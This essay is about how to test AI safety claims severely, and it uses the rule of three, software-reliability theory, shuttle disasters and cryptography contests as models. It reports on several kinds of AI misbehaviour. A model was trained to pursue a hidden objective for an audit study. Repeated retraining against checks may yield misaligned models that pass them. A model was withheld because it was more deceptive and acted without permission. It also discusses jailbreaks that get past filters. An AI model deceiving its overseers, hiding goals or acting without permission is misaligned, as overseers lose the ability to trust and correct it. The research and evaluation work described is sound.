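The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2018) says Popper called such tests severe but never adequately defined the word. In *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2019), she says a claim passes a severe test only if the test would probably have refuted the claim had it been false. She calls a result "bad evidence, no test" if nobody did anything that could have exposed a flaw.

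Mayo gives an example from Duke University, where more than 100 patients joined trials of personalised cancer treatment between 2007 and 2010. Two researchers, Anil Potti and Joseph Nevins, had built a model to predict which chemotherapy would work for each patient. Researchers normally check such a model on data they did not use to build it. A student warned that the team had kept only the samples that fitted the model best and removed more than half of the originals. When statisticians at another centre kept the data for building the model separate from the data for checking it, the model predicted no better than chance. Potti objected that they hadn't used his method. The model had passed its original check, but it would have done so even if it didn't work.

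A claim can also be probable without being well tested. Mayo points out that physicists had long thought the Higgs particle probably existed before they could show in 2012 that it did. A company may have good reasons to trust its filter before anyone attacks it, such as a capable team and a proven design, but it shouldn't describe those reasons as the result of a test.

Some philosophers object that no broad theory can pass a severe test in Mayo's sense. Newton's theory of gravity passed every test for two centuries, but those tests could not have detected the errors that Einstein later described. Broad safety claims have the same problem, because reviewers who would have caught any familiar type of attack may have had no chance of catching a type that nobody had thought of. The Swiss intrusion test, for example, was a fairly severe test of the voting system's defences against outsiders,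 but not of its protection against insiders. A company reporting a clean result should therefore list the types of flaw its reviewers would probably have found and those they would probably have missed.

### An offer nobody took up

A man who posted ideas about AI alignment on an online forum offered $1,000 to anyone who changed his view. Nobody took up the offer. He suspected that critics had too little to gain, because solving alignment would win admiration while refuting other people's proposals would mostly annoy them. Another member said he hadn't known about the offer because it was on the man's profile page, and he rarely looked at those.

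The silence was not evidence that the man's ideas were right, because hardly anyone had tried to refute them. Bramah's padlock also stayed shut for decades while hardly anyone tried to open it. The size of a prize and how long it has gone unclaimed are therefore poor measures of how well a design has been tested. A company should report how many people seriously tried to break its design, how long they spent and what they had broken before. If nobody tried, it should say so, because "no breaks" would mislead readers.

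### The rule of three

When people have tried and failed, the number of hours they spent puts a limit on how often breaks could be occurring. Suppose an attacker has the same small chance r of breaking the filter in every hour, whatever happened in the other hours. Then:

P(no breaks in n hours) = (1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

The larger r is, the less likely a clean test becomes. The 95% upper limit is the value of r at which the probability of a clean test is 5%. Since e^(−3) is almost exactly 0.05, rn must be about 3, so r is about 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

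If the testers spend 3,000 hours without a break, the upper limit on the break rate is 1 per 1,000 hours. Suppose the company then expands to ten million users, and 1 in 1,000 of them spends 100 hours attacking the filter. That makes 1,000,000 attack-hours, so the clean test is compatible with anything from zero to 1,000 breaks after scaling.

| Hours without a break | 95% upper limit | Breaks compatible with this in 1,000,000 hours |
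|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 per 100 hours | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 per 1,000 hours | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 per 10,000 hours | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 per 1,000,000 hours | 1 |

To support a claim that attackers would break the design no more than once per 1,000,000 hours of trying, the company would need about 3,000,000 hours of attempts in which nobody succeeds, or roughly 1,500 people attacking full-time for a year.

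The 95% is easy to misread. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that if the true rate were above the limit, a clean test would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring. The probability that the rate is below the limit is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test.

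The same calculation applies to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are at least as safe, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a fatality. According to Strigini (2021), this would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

### Why attackers don't fit the rule

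Attackers differ greatly in skill, so their hours are not interchangeable. Suppose 30 testers spent 100 hours each, and only 1 attacker in 1,000 can break the filter in that time. If the company had picked its testers at random, the chance that at least one of them could break it would be about 3% (1 − 0.999³⁰). If 10,000 attackers try after scaling, the company should expect about ten who can. Recruiting people who have broken similar systems helps much more than adding hours from people who haven't.

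The chance of success also changes as attackers learn. The people who got through Anthropic's public challenge needed most of its week, so 3,000 people spending an hour each would have been a much weaker test than 30 people spending 100 hours each. Once someone publishes a method that works, thousands of others can copy it, and the number of breaks may far exceed 1,000 unless the company repairs the filter quickly.

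The errors can also make a filter look worse than it is. Reviewers may break it more often than ordinary users would if they have seen the design or if the company has switched off account bans.

Statisticians can allow for some doubt about whether tests are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) considers the worst patterns that an assessor can't rule out. In some, the tests are related in a way that makes a run without failures likely even when the software fails too often. Thirty testers who all learned from the same list of published jailbreaks could easily produce such a run.

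For these reasons, the rule is a poor forecast of what attackers will do, but it is still a good way to check whether a company is overstating its safety. Anyone who claims 1 break per 1,000,000 hours after testing for 3,000 hours must be relying on something besides the test.

### Littlewood and Strigini on the limits of testing

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, who study software reliability, made the classic argument about how little a clean test can show. Aviation rules wanted catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer with no prior opinion should expect after t₀ hours without a failure. Under their assumptions:

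P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without one. To have a 50% chance of a billion hours without failure, it would first have to pass a billion hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. If the same formula applied to attacks, a design that had survived 3,000 hours of them would have only a 0.3% chance of surviving the next 1,000,000.

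Repairing faults as they appear improves reliability less and less. In one command-and-control system, the average time to the next failure rose from about 289 units after 40 faults had been fixed to about 1,054 after 130. Reliability grew less than fourfold while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, leaving those that rarely cause one. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

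Littlewood and Strigini thought other evidence would raise confidence only modestly. If a company's methods have produced ten good systems out of ten, an observer with no other information should put the chance that the eleventh will be good at 11 in 12, or about 92%, which is far too low for an airliner. They suggested designing the surrounding system so that no single piece of software has to be that reliable, and noted that British nuclear guidelines never allowed a claimed failure rate below one in 10,000 demands for safety software.

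In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini kept their basic argument but denied having set one numerical limit for all systems. Faster computers had made long simulated tests practical, so doubts about the test itself, such as whether its equipment could recognise a failure, mattered more. An AI company that runs a million automated attacks has the same problem if its automated grader misses harmful answers.

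Some tests imitate ordinary use, whereas adversarial reviewers look for inputs that ordinary users almost never produce. Reviewers may find in an afternoon a fault that would otherwise appear once in 5,000 years. But because reviewers don't behave like ordinary users, nobody can use their results to calculate how often the design would fail in ordinary use.

#### Adding what people knew before the test

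Later researchers have tried to combine test results with earlier evidence without exaggerating either. In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only the beliefs she can defend, such as 90% confidence that a car has met a target. The method then finds which detailed beliefs consistent with her statement give the lowest confidence after the test.

Zhao and colleagues applied this to the fatality example. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before any road test, that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers. Her odds are 9 to 1, and she needs 19 to 1 to be 95% confident that the cars are at least as safe as humans. The test only has to roughly double her odds, which takes 69 million miles without a fatality. If she starts at 10%, the test has to multiply her odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles, more than the rule of three requires. A company can save a lot of testing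 with strong earlier evidence, but someone has to check that evidence just as carefully.

Companies can also make a smaller claim, about how much longer a fleet can run before the chance of an accident exceeds an agreed limit. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate this period, which they call the confidence horizon, in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*. Safe operation extends the horizon. A growing fleet uses up the allowed risk faster, so its horizon, measured in months, lengthens more slowly than that of a fleet of constant size. The method depends on mishaps being roughly independent, so it works better for faulty brakes than for a jailbreak that spreads in a day.

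Careless records can make any of these methods overstate safety. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that counting failures without recording their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to be cautious. In their example, a car's safety monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two needless interventions and two missed dangers. An assessor who sees only "four failures" in the log can't tell how many could have killed someone. The company with the chat filter should likewise record harmful answers separately from refusals of harmless requests.

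### Updating the chance of a flaw

A company often cares less about the rate of breaks than about whether the design has a serious flaw at all. It can work this out from the chance of a flaw before the review, p, and the review's detection power, d:

P(flaw | nothing found) = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose p is 20% and d is 60%, as in the earlier example of what a review is worth. Of 1,000 such designs, 200 have a serious flaw. Reviewers find the flaw in 120 of them, which leaves 880 designs with a clean report. Eighty of those 880 are flawed, so a clean report lowers the chance of a serious flaw from 20% to 9.1% (80 ÷ 880).

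A second, independent team with the same detection power would find 48 of the remaining 80 flaws, and the chance would fall to 3.8% (32 ÷ 832). But if the second team has the same training and repeats the first team's attacks, it will miss the same 80 flaws and the chance will stay at 9.1%. A real second team usually falls in between. If it finds 30% of what the first team missed, the chance falls to 6.5%.

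| Chance of a flaw before the review | Detection power 10% | Detection power 60% | Detection power 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.8% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 18.4% | 9.1% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 47.4% | 28.6% | 9.1% |

If a review has only 10% detection power, finding no flaw hardly changes the probability that one exists. A company that starts with a 50% chance of a flaw needs an excellent review to reach the same probability that the company in the example reached after an ordinary one.

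The formula assumes that reviewers never raise a false alarm by reporting a serious flaw in a sound design. If they did so for 10% of sound designs, the chance of a flaw after a clean report would rise only from 9.1% to 10%. False alarms matter much more when reviewers do report a flaw, because only 120 of the 200 flaw reports would be correct. Having someone else reproduce each break removes most false alarms.

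### Estimating detection power

Companies rarely know their reviewers' detection power, and a guess of 60% may be badly wrong. They can estimate it by planting flaws, a method Harlan Mills of IBM proposed for software in 1972. Engineers add, say, 20 flaws to the test copy without telling the reviewers where. If the reviewers find 12, their detection power for flaws like these is about 60%, but with only 20 flaws, the 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 81%.

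In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which had only black-box access, failed. This suggests that access affects a team's ability to find the problem, though one failure isn't enough to tell how much.

The main weakness of planting flaws is that engineers can plant only those they have thought of. Reviewers may be good at finding these but poor at finding flaws nobody expected. Engineers also tend to make planted flaws too easy to find, and looking for them takes reviewers' time away from real ones. Someone must also remove every planted flaw before launch.

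The alternative is to compare what two teams find, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some and seeing how many turn up in the next catch. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws, another finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws (6 of 12). If it also found half of all the flaws, there must be 20:

total ≈ 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Together the teams found 16 different flaws (12 + 10 − 6), so about 4 remain.

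This works only if the teams are independent and all flaws are about equally hard to find. Suppose instead that the design has 6 obvious flaws, which any team would find, and 30 obscure ones, of which the first team finds 6 and the second finds 4 others. The lists would look the same as before, but 20 flaws would remain instead of 4. In 2000, Lionel Briand and colleagues tested such estimates on real software inspections and found that with too few inspectors, none of the formulas was accurate enough, and they could substantially underestimate the number of faults. If two teams divide the work, the estimate will be too high, because they find fewer of the same flaws than independent teams would.

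Comparing lists also doesn't work when both lists are empty. The company can instead compare smaller failures, such as single forbidden questions that each team got answered, but it then has to assume that serious flaws are about as hard to find, and they are probably harder. Planting flaws still gives an answer after a clean test, so a company that expects a clean test should plant them beforehand.

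### What newcomers find in bug bounties

Bounties provide some evidence on whether long scrutiny finds all the flaws. A 2017 study of 35 public bounty programmes by Thomas Maillart and colleagues found that a participant's chance of finding another flaw in the same programme fell too quickly for higher rewards to reasonably make up for it. Participants therefore had good reason to move to newly opened programmes, where easy flaws remained. Organisations did better by attracting a large crowd, because different people bring different expertise.

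A drop in reports may therefore mean that the participants have left, so a company should invite new people before concluding that few flaws remain. Experts from outside Anthropic's bounty broke a filter that the bounty's participants had not fully broken. This shows that newcomers can find more, but not how much more, because nobody knows what the participants would have found with extra time.

### Testing the idea on cryptography

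Cryptographers have published designs for decades and recorded which ones were broken, so their competitions are the best available way to check what it means when nobody breaks a design.

#### How the Advanced Encryption Standard was chosen

Cryptographers broke Magenta, one of the 15 candidates for the US encryption standard, at the 1998 conference where its designers presented it. They found weaknesses in several others over the following year. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) named five finalists in August 1999, and in October 2000 it chose Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, to become the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES).

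Nobody had broken any of the five finalists, but the attempts had still produced useful evidence. These ciphers scramble a message in repeated rounds, and cryptographers attacked versions with fewer rounds. With a 128-bit key, they could break Rijndael when it used 7 of its 10 rounds, leaving a margin of three rounds. Serpent, another finalist, had a much larger margin. NIST judged Rijndael's margin adequate and chose it for its overall combination of security, speed and ease of use.

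That judgement has held up so far. In 2011 researchers found an attack on the full version of AES-128 that is about four times faster than trying every key, but the attack would still take far longer than the age of the universe. An AI company gets similar evidence when it switches off some safeguards for its testers, because it learns how much protection the system could lose before it failed.

#### The post-quantum competition

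In 2016 NIST asked for designs that could resist quantum computers, which would break the methods that now protect most internet traffic. It accepted 69 for the first round in December 2017. In 2023 Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer who worked on several entries and has often criticised NIST, counted how many had been broken. He treated a design as broken if someone had shown that its smallest proposed version fell short of the required strength, so his count includes many breaks that were not practical attacks.

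| Group | Designs | Broken by the end of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All first-round designs | 69 | 33 (48%) |
| Unbroken when the first round ended in January 2019 | 48 | 12 (25%) |
| Chosen by NIST for the second round | 28 | 10 (36%) |

Cryptographers broke 21 designs in the first round and 12 later, so about a year of public scrutiny caught roughly 64% of the weak designs at most (21 ÷ 33), and less if more designs are broken in the future. One in four of the designs that survived the first round was broken within the next four years. Few companies can expect their reviewers to do better than cryptographers around the world did in a year with full access.

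The designs NIST selected did worse than the wider group that had survived the first round, likely in part because cryptographers concentrated on the designs still in the contest. Some of the rejected designs may be unbroken only because people stopped trying to break them.

#### Rainbow and SIKE

Two designs were broken very late. Rainbow, a digital signature method from 2005, had already reached the final group when Ward Beullens published an attack on it in February 2022. The attack could recover a secret key for Rainbow's smallest version in about 53 hours on a laptop.

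SIKE is a method for agreeing on secret keys, based on an idea from 2011. On 5 July 2022, NIST advanced it to a fourth round of evaluation. Less than four weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published an attack that broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. They used a theorem from 1997 that cryptographers had not connected with SIKE. More years of trying the familiar attacks would probably not have revealed the weakness, because finding it took someone who knew a different part of mathematics.

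In 2017 Christophe Petit showed that extra information SIKE's method makes public could be used to break some unusual variants of the method. The attack did not work on SIKE itself, so its designers could reasonably continue. But people who judged SIKE only by its unbroken record would have missed this warning, which turned out to matter.

Surviving years of attack is still some evidence that a design is secure. Classic McEliece, another candidate, builds on a system from 1978 that cryptographers have attacked for more than forty years without finding a serious weakness. That system stayed the same throughout, whereas AI companies often revise a filter within months, and each revision makes some of the earlier evidence out of date.

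#### Where the competition stands

NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024, based on Kyber, Dilithium and SPHINCS+, and planned another based on Falcon. Kyber, Dilithium and Falcon all depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In April 2024, Yilei Chen had announced a quantum method for solving some lattice problems, which alarmed many cryptographers. The alarm lasted eight days, until two of them independently found an error in the method.

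In March 2025 NIST chose HQC as a backup for Kyber and expected to finish standardizing it in 2027. HQC relies on error-correcting codes instead of lattices, so a single discovery is less likely to break both. NIST had also opened a contest for more signature methods, partly to depend less on lattices. It accepted 40 designs in 2023, and attackers broke several within weeks. By October 2024 NIST had narrowed the list to 14.

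## Deciding whether to repair, test again, stop or scale

A serious review usually finds an attack that works. How the company should respond depends on the kind of mistake that let the attack through.

### Slips, design flaws and false assumptions

Suppose a company claims that nobody can get more than two full answers past its chat filter, and a tester gets five. This break could have quite different causes.

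| Cause | Example | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| A slip in the build | Someone left the filter switched off in the phone app | Correct it, look for the same slip elsewhere and find out why the usual checks missed it |
| A flaw in the design | The filter judges each message alone and can't recognise a request spread over several | Redesign the filter and review everything that relied on the old design |
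| A false assumption in the claim | The company assumed that each person would have one account, but the tester opened forty | Rewrite the claim, then add a safeguard or give up the uses that the new claim doesn't support |

A slip is the easiest of these to correct, so people are tempted to call every finding a slip. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of an American space shuttle, criticizes the many investigators who identify the part that broke and the person closest to it, repair the part, retrain or replace the person, and wrongly believe they have solved the underlying problem. Washington's elections board avoided this mistake when it gave up online ballots over one careless line of code.

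The space shuttle flew for two decades on a false assumption, written into NASA's design rules, that its external fuel tank would shed no debris. On *Columbia*'s first flight, in 1981, debris damaged the heat shield so badly that NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, engineers said afterwards that they would have had trouble clearing the shuttle to fly if they had known this would happen. NASA repaired the tiles and kept flying, although the flight had shown that part of its safety claim was false. In 2003 a piece of foam from the tank fatally damaged *Columbia*'s wing.

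### Repairs that explain the failure

The philosopher Imre Lakatos described good and bad ways to answer a counterexample in *Proofs and Refutations*, an imaginary classroom discussion of a theorem about solid shapes. Under the theorem, the number of corners, minus edges, plus faces, is always 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle has twice as many of each, so it gives 4.

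One pupil replies that the hollow cube isn't a real polyhedron and changes the definition to exclude it. Lakatos called this monster-barring. It rescues the theorem, but nobody learns why the hollow cube was a problem, and the next odd shape will need another definition. A better reply is to go back to the proof, which starts by removing one face and stretching the rest of the surface flat. That can't work for the hollow cube, because its inner surface isn't attached to its outer one. Someone who understands this will also expect trouble from a picture frame, which can't be stretched flat this way either, and some picture frames do give 0.

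A company can respond to a successful attack without fixing its cause, either by adding the tester's exact wording to a list of forbidden phrases or by announcing that the attack was never within the scope of the claim. To check whether a repair fixes the cause, the company can ask its engineers to explain why the attack worked and to name other attacks that should have worked for the same reason. Someone then tries those attacks on both the old and new versions. If they work on the old version but fail on the new one, the engineers have probably repaired the cause. If none of them works even on the old version, the explanation is probably wrong, even if the repair blocks the original attack.

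Blocking one known attack is reasonable in an emergency, since a redesign may take months. The company should record the block as temporary and keep the finding open.

### Why a repaired design needs new attackers

After a repair, a company should at least repeat the attack that succeeded. OpenAI did something like this in 2026, after employees using a model built for long tasks saw it misbehave in ways that earlier tests had missed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access, wrote new tests, added a monitor that follows a whole task, and then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and that it judged every missed action to be of low severity.

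That was a sensible first check, and OpenAI restored only limited access. But it had designed the safeguards after studying those failures, so good results on the same cases are weak evidence of how well the safeguards would handle failures nobody had seen yet.

Clymer and colleagues try to avoid this problem in their example safety case. Their hypothetical developer doesn't train its safeguards on the red team's attacks, except through the same routine patching it would do for the public service. Otherwise the safeguards might become good at stopping only those testers. A company can also hold some attackers in reserve, but each group can provide a fresh test only once, because engineers start building against its attacks as soon as they read its report.

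Repeated testing can fit a design to the test even if nobody intends it. In *Putting up Bumpers*, Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman proposes using many largely independent checks to detect misalignment in an AI model. When a check gives a warning, developers look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again. Bowman acknowledges that each round selects for models that can pass the checks. He thinks developers could plausibly repeat the process thousands of times without much harm if they had excellent versions of all the checks he lists. But with only two or three checks and some bad luck, a handful of rounds could produce a dangerous model that passes.

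Some invented numbers show why the number of attempts matters. Suppose the checks catch 90% of dangerous models:

| Dangerous models among 100 versions | Safe versions that pass | Dangerous versions that pass | Share of passing versions that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 5 | 9% |
| 90 | 10 | 9 | 47% |

A company whose twentieth version was the first to pass probably belongs in the second row of the table, since so many failures suggest that its training usually produces dangerous models. The true figure may be worse than 47%, because the table treats each version as a new draw. Real developers adjust their training until the warnings stop, which may teach the model to avoid triggering them.

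A company should decide beforehand how many rounds of testing it will allow, and report how many versions failed before one passed. Bowman says developers who keep failing in consistent ways should change plans and explain as well as they can why alignment seems out of reach. He also wants researchers who know every check to try to build a deliberately misaligned model that passes them all. If they fail, he counts that as only indirect evidence of safety, because so many different misaligned models are possible.

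### Who has to prove what

Even after repairs and new tests, the evidence is often inconclusive. That leads to a launch if engineers have to prove that the launch is dangerous, but to a delay if managers have to prove that it is safe.

#### *Challenger*

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the coldest temperature of any earlier launch. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). Robert Ebeling, one of Thiokol's managers, later told investigators that they were "way below our data base".

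NASA officials questioned the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it over their engineers' objections. The company later explained that its engineers could not prove that flying below 53°F was unsafe. The Online Ethics Center says NASA put the burden of proof on those who thought the flight risky, which the engineer Roger Boisjoly had never seen it do. To prove the risk, he needed test data on the effects of cold, which he had been requesting since the previous summer.

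Another contractor, Rockwell, was worried about ice on the launch pad, and its representative told NASA that it "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* reports that the NASA manager who heard this took it as a concern, not a request to cancel the launch. If NASA had required proof of safety, Rockwell's statement alone would have stopped the countdown.

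The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident called the launch decision flawed and thought it highly unlikely that officials would have launched had they known all the facts. Since 1982, NASA had classified the O-rings as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In 1985 it restricted launches because of O-ring damage, but a project manager waived the restriction for six flights in a row. The senior officials responsible for the launch knew about neither the restriction nor the waivers, and the problem was missing from several inches of readiness paperwork. The commission also found that NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the faulty joint as a problem, then failed to fix it, and finally accepted the risk.

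#### *Columbia*

When foam hit *Columbia*'s left wing during its launch in January 2003, NASA's engineers had no picture clear enough to show the damage. Spaceflight Now recounts that they asked for images of the shuttle in orbit because they had never seen such a large piece strike a shuttle so late in its ascent. Another government agency had offered to take some, but Hal Gehman, who led the inquiry, told Congress that bureaucracy kept NASA from accepting, according to Furniss. In effect, the engineers had to show that *Columbia* was in danger before they could get the pictures that might have shown it. The shuttle broke up on its return, and its crew of seven died. Gehman said nobody knew whether the pictures would have changed the outcome.

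The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had relied on past success instead of running tests to find out why parts weren't meeting their requirements. NASA's safety staff had often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis. The earlier *Challenger* commission had asked for a safety office with direct authority across the agency, but NASA set one up without that authority, and safety work continued to depend on the shuttle and other programmes for money. In 2002 a task force suggested that a launch should need three approvals, one of them from an independent safety body. The board didn't think this was a perfect solution, but it agreed that such a body must be able to stop a launch.

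#### A workable rule

Investigators already know the outcome, which makes every ignored warning look decisive. Before the accidents, NASA had flown many times with worn O-rings and foam strikes. Nobody can prove that a shuttle or an AI model is perfectly safe, so a rule that required such proof would stop every launch.

A company can instead take on the burden of meeting a criterion it set in advance. Anyone who wants to delay the launch then has to give a specific reason, such as "We have never tested it this cold," but does not have to prove that harm will follow. The launch waits until someone answers the objection or the person in charge accepts the risk in writing.

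OpenAI applies a similar rule to alarms about its agents. When its monitoring system reports a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). This rule allows a pause without proof of danger, but the system adds an estimated 20% to the computing it monitors, and false alarms will interrupt some harmless work.

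### Turning attackers' effort into a decision

A company that accepts the burden of proof still needs to compare its test results with a limit. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, red-team members produce curves showing how many forbidden requests they fulfilled after a given number of hours. The developer then uses these curves to estimate how much harm the AI assistant adds:

risk per year = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

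added risk = risk with the guarded assistant − risk with no assistant

Experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage and how long attackers would keep trying. The red team's results show how much time the safeguards add. A person who makes Q requests an hour needs r ÷ Q hours to make r requests without safeguards. If getting past the safeguards takes E(r) hours, that person needs r ÷ Q + E(r) hours to reach the same chance of success.

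Suppose the safeguards cost every attacker 200 hours. The other figures here are also invented.

| Hours the attacker will spend | Attempts out of 1,000 | Success with no assistant | Success with an unguarded assistant | Success with a guarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 300 | 400 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1% | 4% | 3% |
| **Successes per 1,000 attempts** | | **1.4** | **9** | **3.8** |

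An attacker with 300 hours spends 200 of them getting past the safeguards, so he does no better than someone who has 100 hours with an unguarded assistant. The guarded assistant raises the number of successes per 1,000 attempts from 1.4 to 3.8, an increase of 2.4. With ten attempts a year and $1bn of damage per success, the added risk is $24m a year. If the limit is $30m a year, the developer may release the assistant.

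The imaginary developer must keep monitoring the safeguards after release, so its red team continues working for months at a time. If someone publishes a jailbreak that raises the successes to 7.5 per 1,000 attempts, the added risk becomes $61m, and the developer must strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

The developer allows itself a month to respond. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk took three months to pass the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, because attackers still needed time for the rest of their work. The researchers recommend rehearsing the response before release. A month would be far too long if an attacker could cause great harm within days, a case they leave for future research.

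They call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and this is a serious weakness. If there are thirty attempts a year instead of ten, the added risk in the first example is $72m and the developer can't release the assistant, even though its filter and red team results are the same. Nobody knows the number of attempts that precisely. The safety case also lists only expert judgement as evidence for several of its claims.

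The model is still useful because critics can see each number and challenge it. If the risk exceeds the limit for some reasonable values of the inputs, the developer hasn't shown that it is below the limit. But always choosing the most pessimistic value isn't a good answer because, as Clymer and colleagues warn, assessments that "cry wolf" burden companies needlessly.

### What AI companies do with findings

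In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for evidence that AI companies act on outsiders' findings. They collected 449 reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 findings. Of these, 211 were adverse results about a particular model or developer that might indicate a safety hazard by the companies' own published standards. They judged 179 of the 211 to be significant risks.

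They found no adequate public response to 154 of those 179 (86%). An adequate response had to be a specific and proportionate measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and the company had to say publicly that it was responding to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

Companies may have addressed some of the 86% of significant risks counted as having no response, because a repair that a company kept quiet, or announced without crediting the outsiders, would not count as a response. The researchers could also include only published findings, and companies may treat private reports differently. But outsiders can't tell a silent repair from no repair, so customers have little reason to assume that a silent company has repaired a flaw. A company could solve this with little effort by publishing a short answer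 to every finding, including those it rejects. Casper and colleagues suggest formal rules for responding and checking repairs, modelled on those for food, drugs, transport and other industries.

#### Safety cases for training

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that had led to several of its incidents. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring. Under them, developers should attack their own test environments with partly trained models, keep records that nobody can alter, and pause a run automatically when a serious alarm goes off. OpenAI said the documentation for a training run should ideally amount to a safety case, but called this an "aspirational north star". The guidelines did not cover the use of models after training.

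The blogger thezvi thought that fully adopting the guidelines would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice. Under the guidelines, the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist have to approve a run, and staff record dissenting views. He wanted the board and ordinary technical staff to have a veto too, because senior managers might all make the same mistake. He also wanted OpenAI to treat a model's attempt to do harm as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. He worried about relying on lists of known risks, since a list can look complete while omitting the risk that matters. He doubted that all of this would amount to an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

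By then, OpenAI had already cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI still hoped to train later models from the same base, so the decision was closer to sending a design back for more work than to abandoning it.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases by 18 November. It also required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by employees, and another before public release. But under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group only makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can reject, so the people who accept the risk are also responsible for sales. A board committee oversees their decisions.

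#### Proof at each threshold

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that every AI developer be required to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before its models pass each threshold of capability. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) traces the idea to an essay that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published eight days earlier. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend mainly on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing, which has become harder as models have improved. The company argues that shared standards are needed so that a cautious developer doesn't fall behind, and says that its own pause in September was costly.

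OpenAI would define the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower figure is better. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Pachocki acknowledged that different laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. It also reports that OpenAI calculated its published figures on its own internal code, so outsiders can't check them, and that the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

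The proposal is right to put the burden of proof on companies. But it doesn't define "sufficient" safeguards or appoint anyone to judge them, though it says that applying the standards will take judgement, so a company could agree to it without knowing what result would stop its next model.

### When a design has survived

After the first tests of its chat filter, the company's only remaining doubt is that real attackers might be more skilled than its testers. It hires two people who have broken similar filters. After 60 hours, one of them gets five full answers with a single method, and the umpire confirms the break. The engineers find that the filter judges each message on its own. They redesign it as version 5, and five people attack the new version.

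None of the five gets more than two full answers. The company may then say that version 5 has survived the review if it meets seven conditions.

| Condition | What the company can show |
|---|---|
| It fixed the claim and the break criterion in advance | The umpire has a dated copy of both |
| The attackers were capable and independent, and had enough access and time | All five had broken similar filters, saw the design and code, spent 100 hours each and received a fee that didn't depend on their conclusion |
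| It knows how hard they tried | Logs show 500 hours of attacks on version 5 |
| It answered every finding | A list gives the cause of each one, and either the repair or the reason for leaving it |
| Attackers tried to break the repairs | The two specialists who attacked version 4 tried again, followed by three newcomers |
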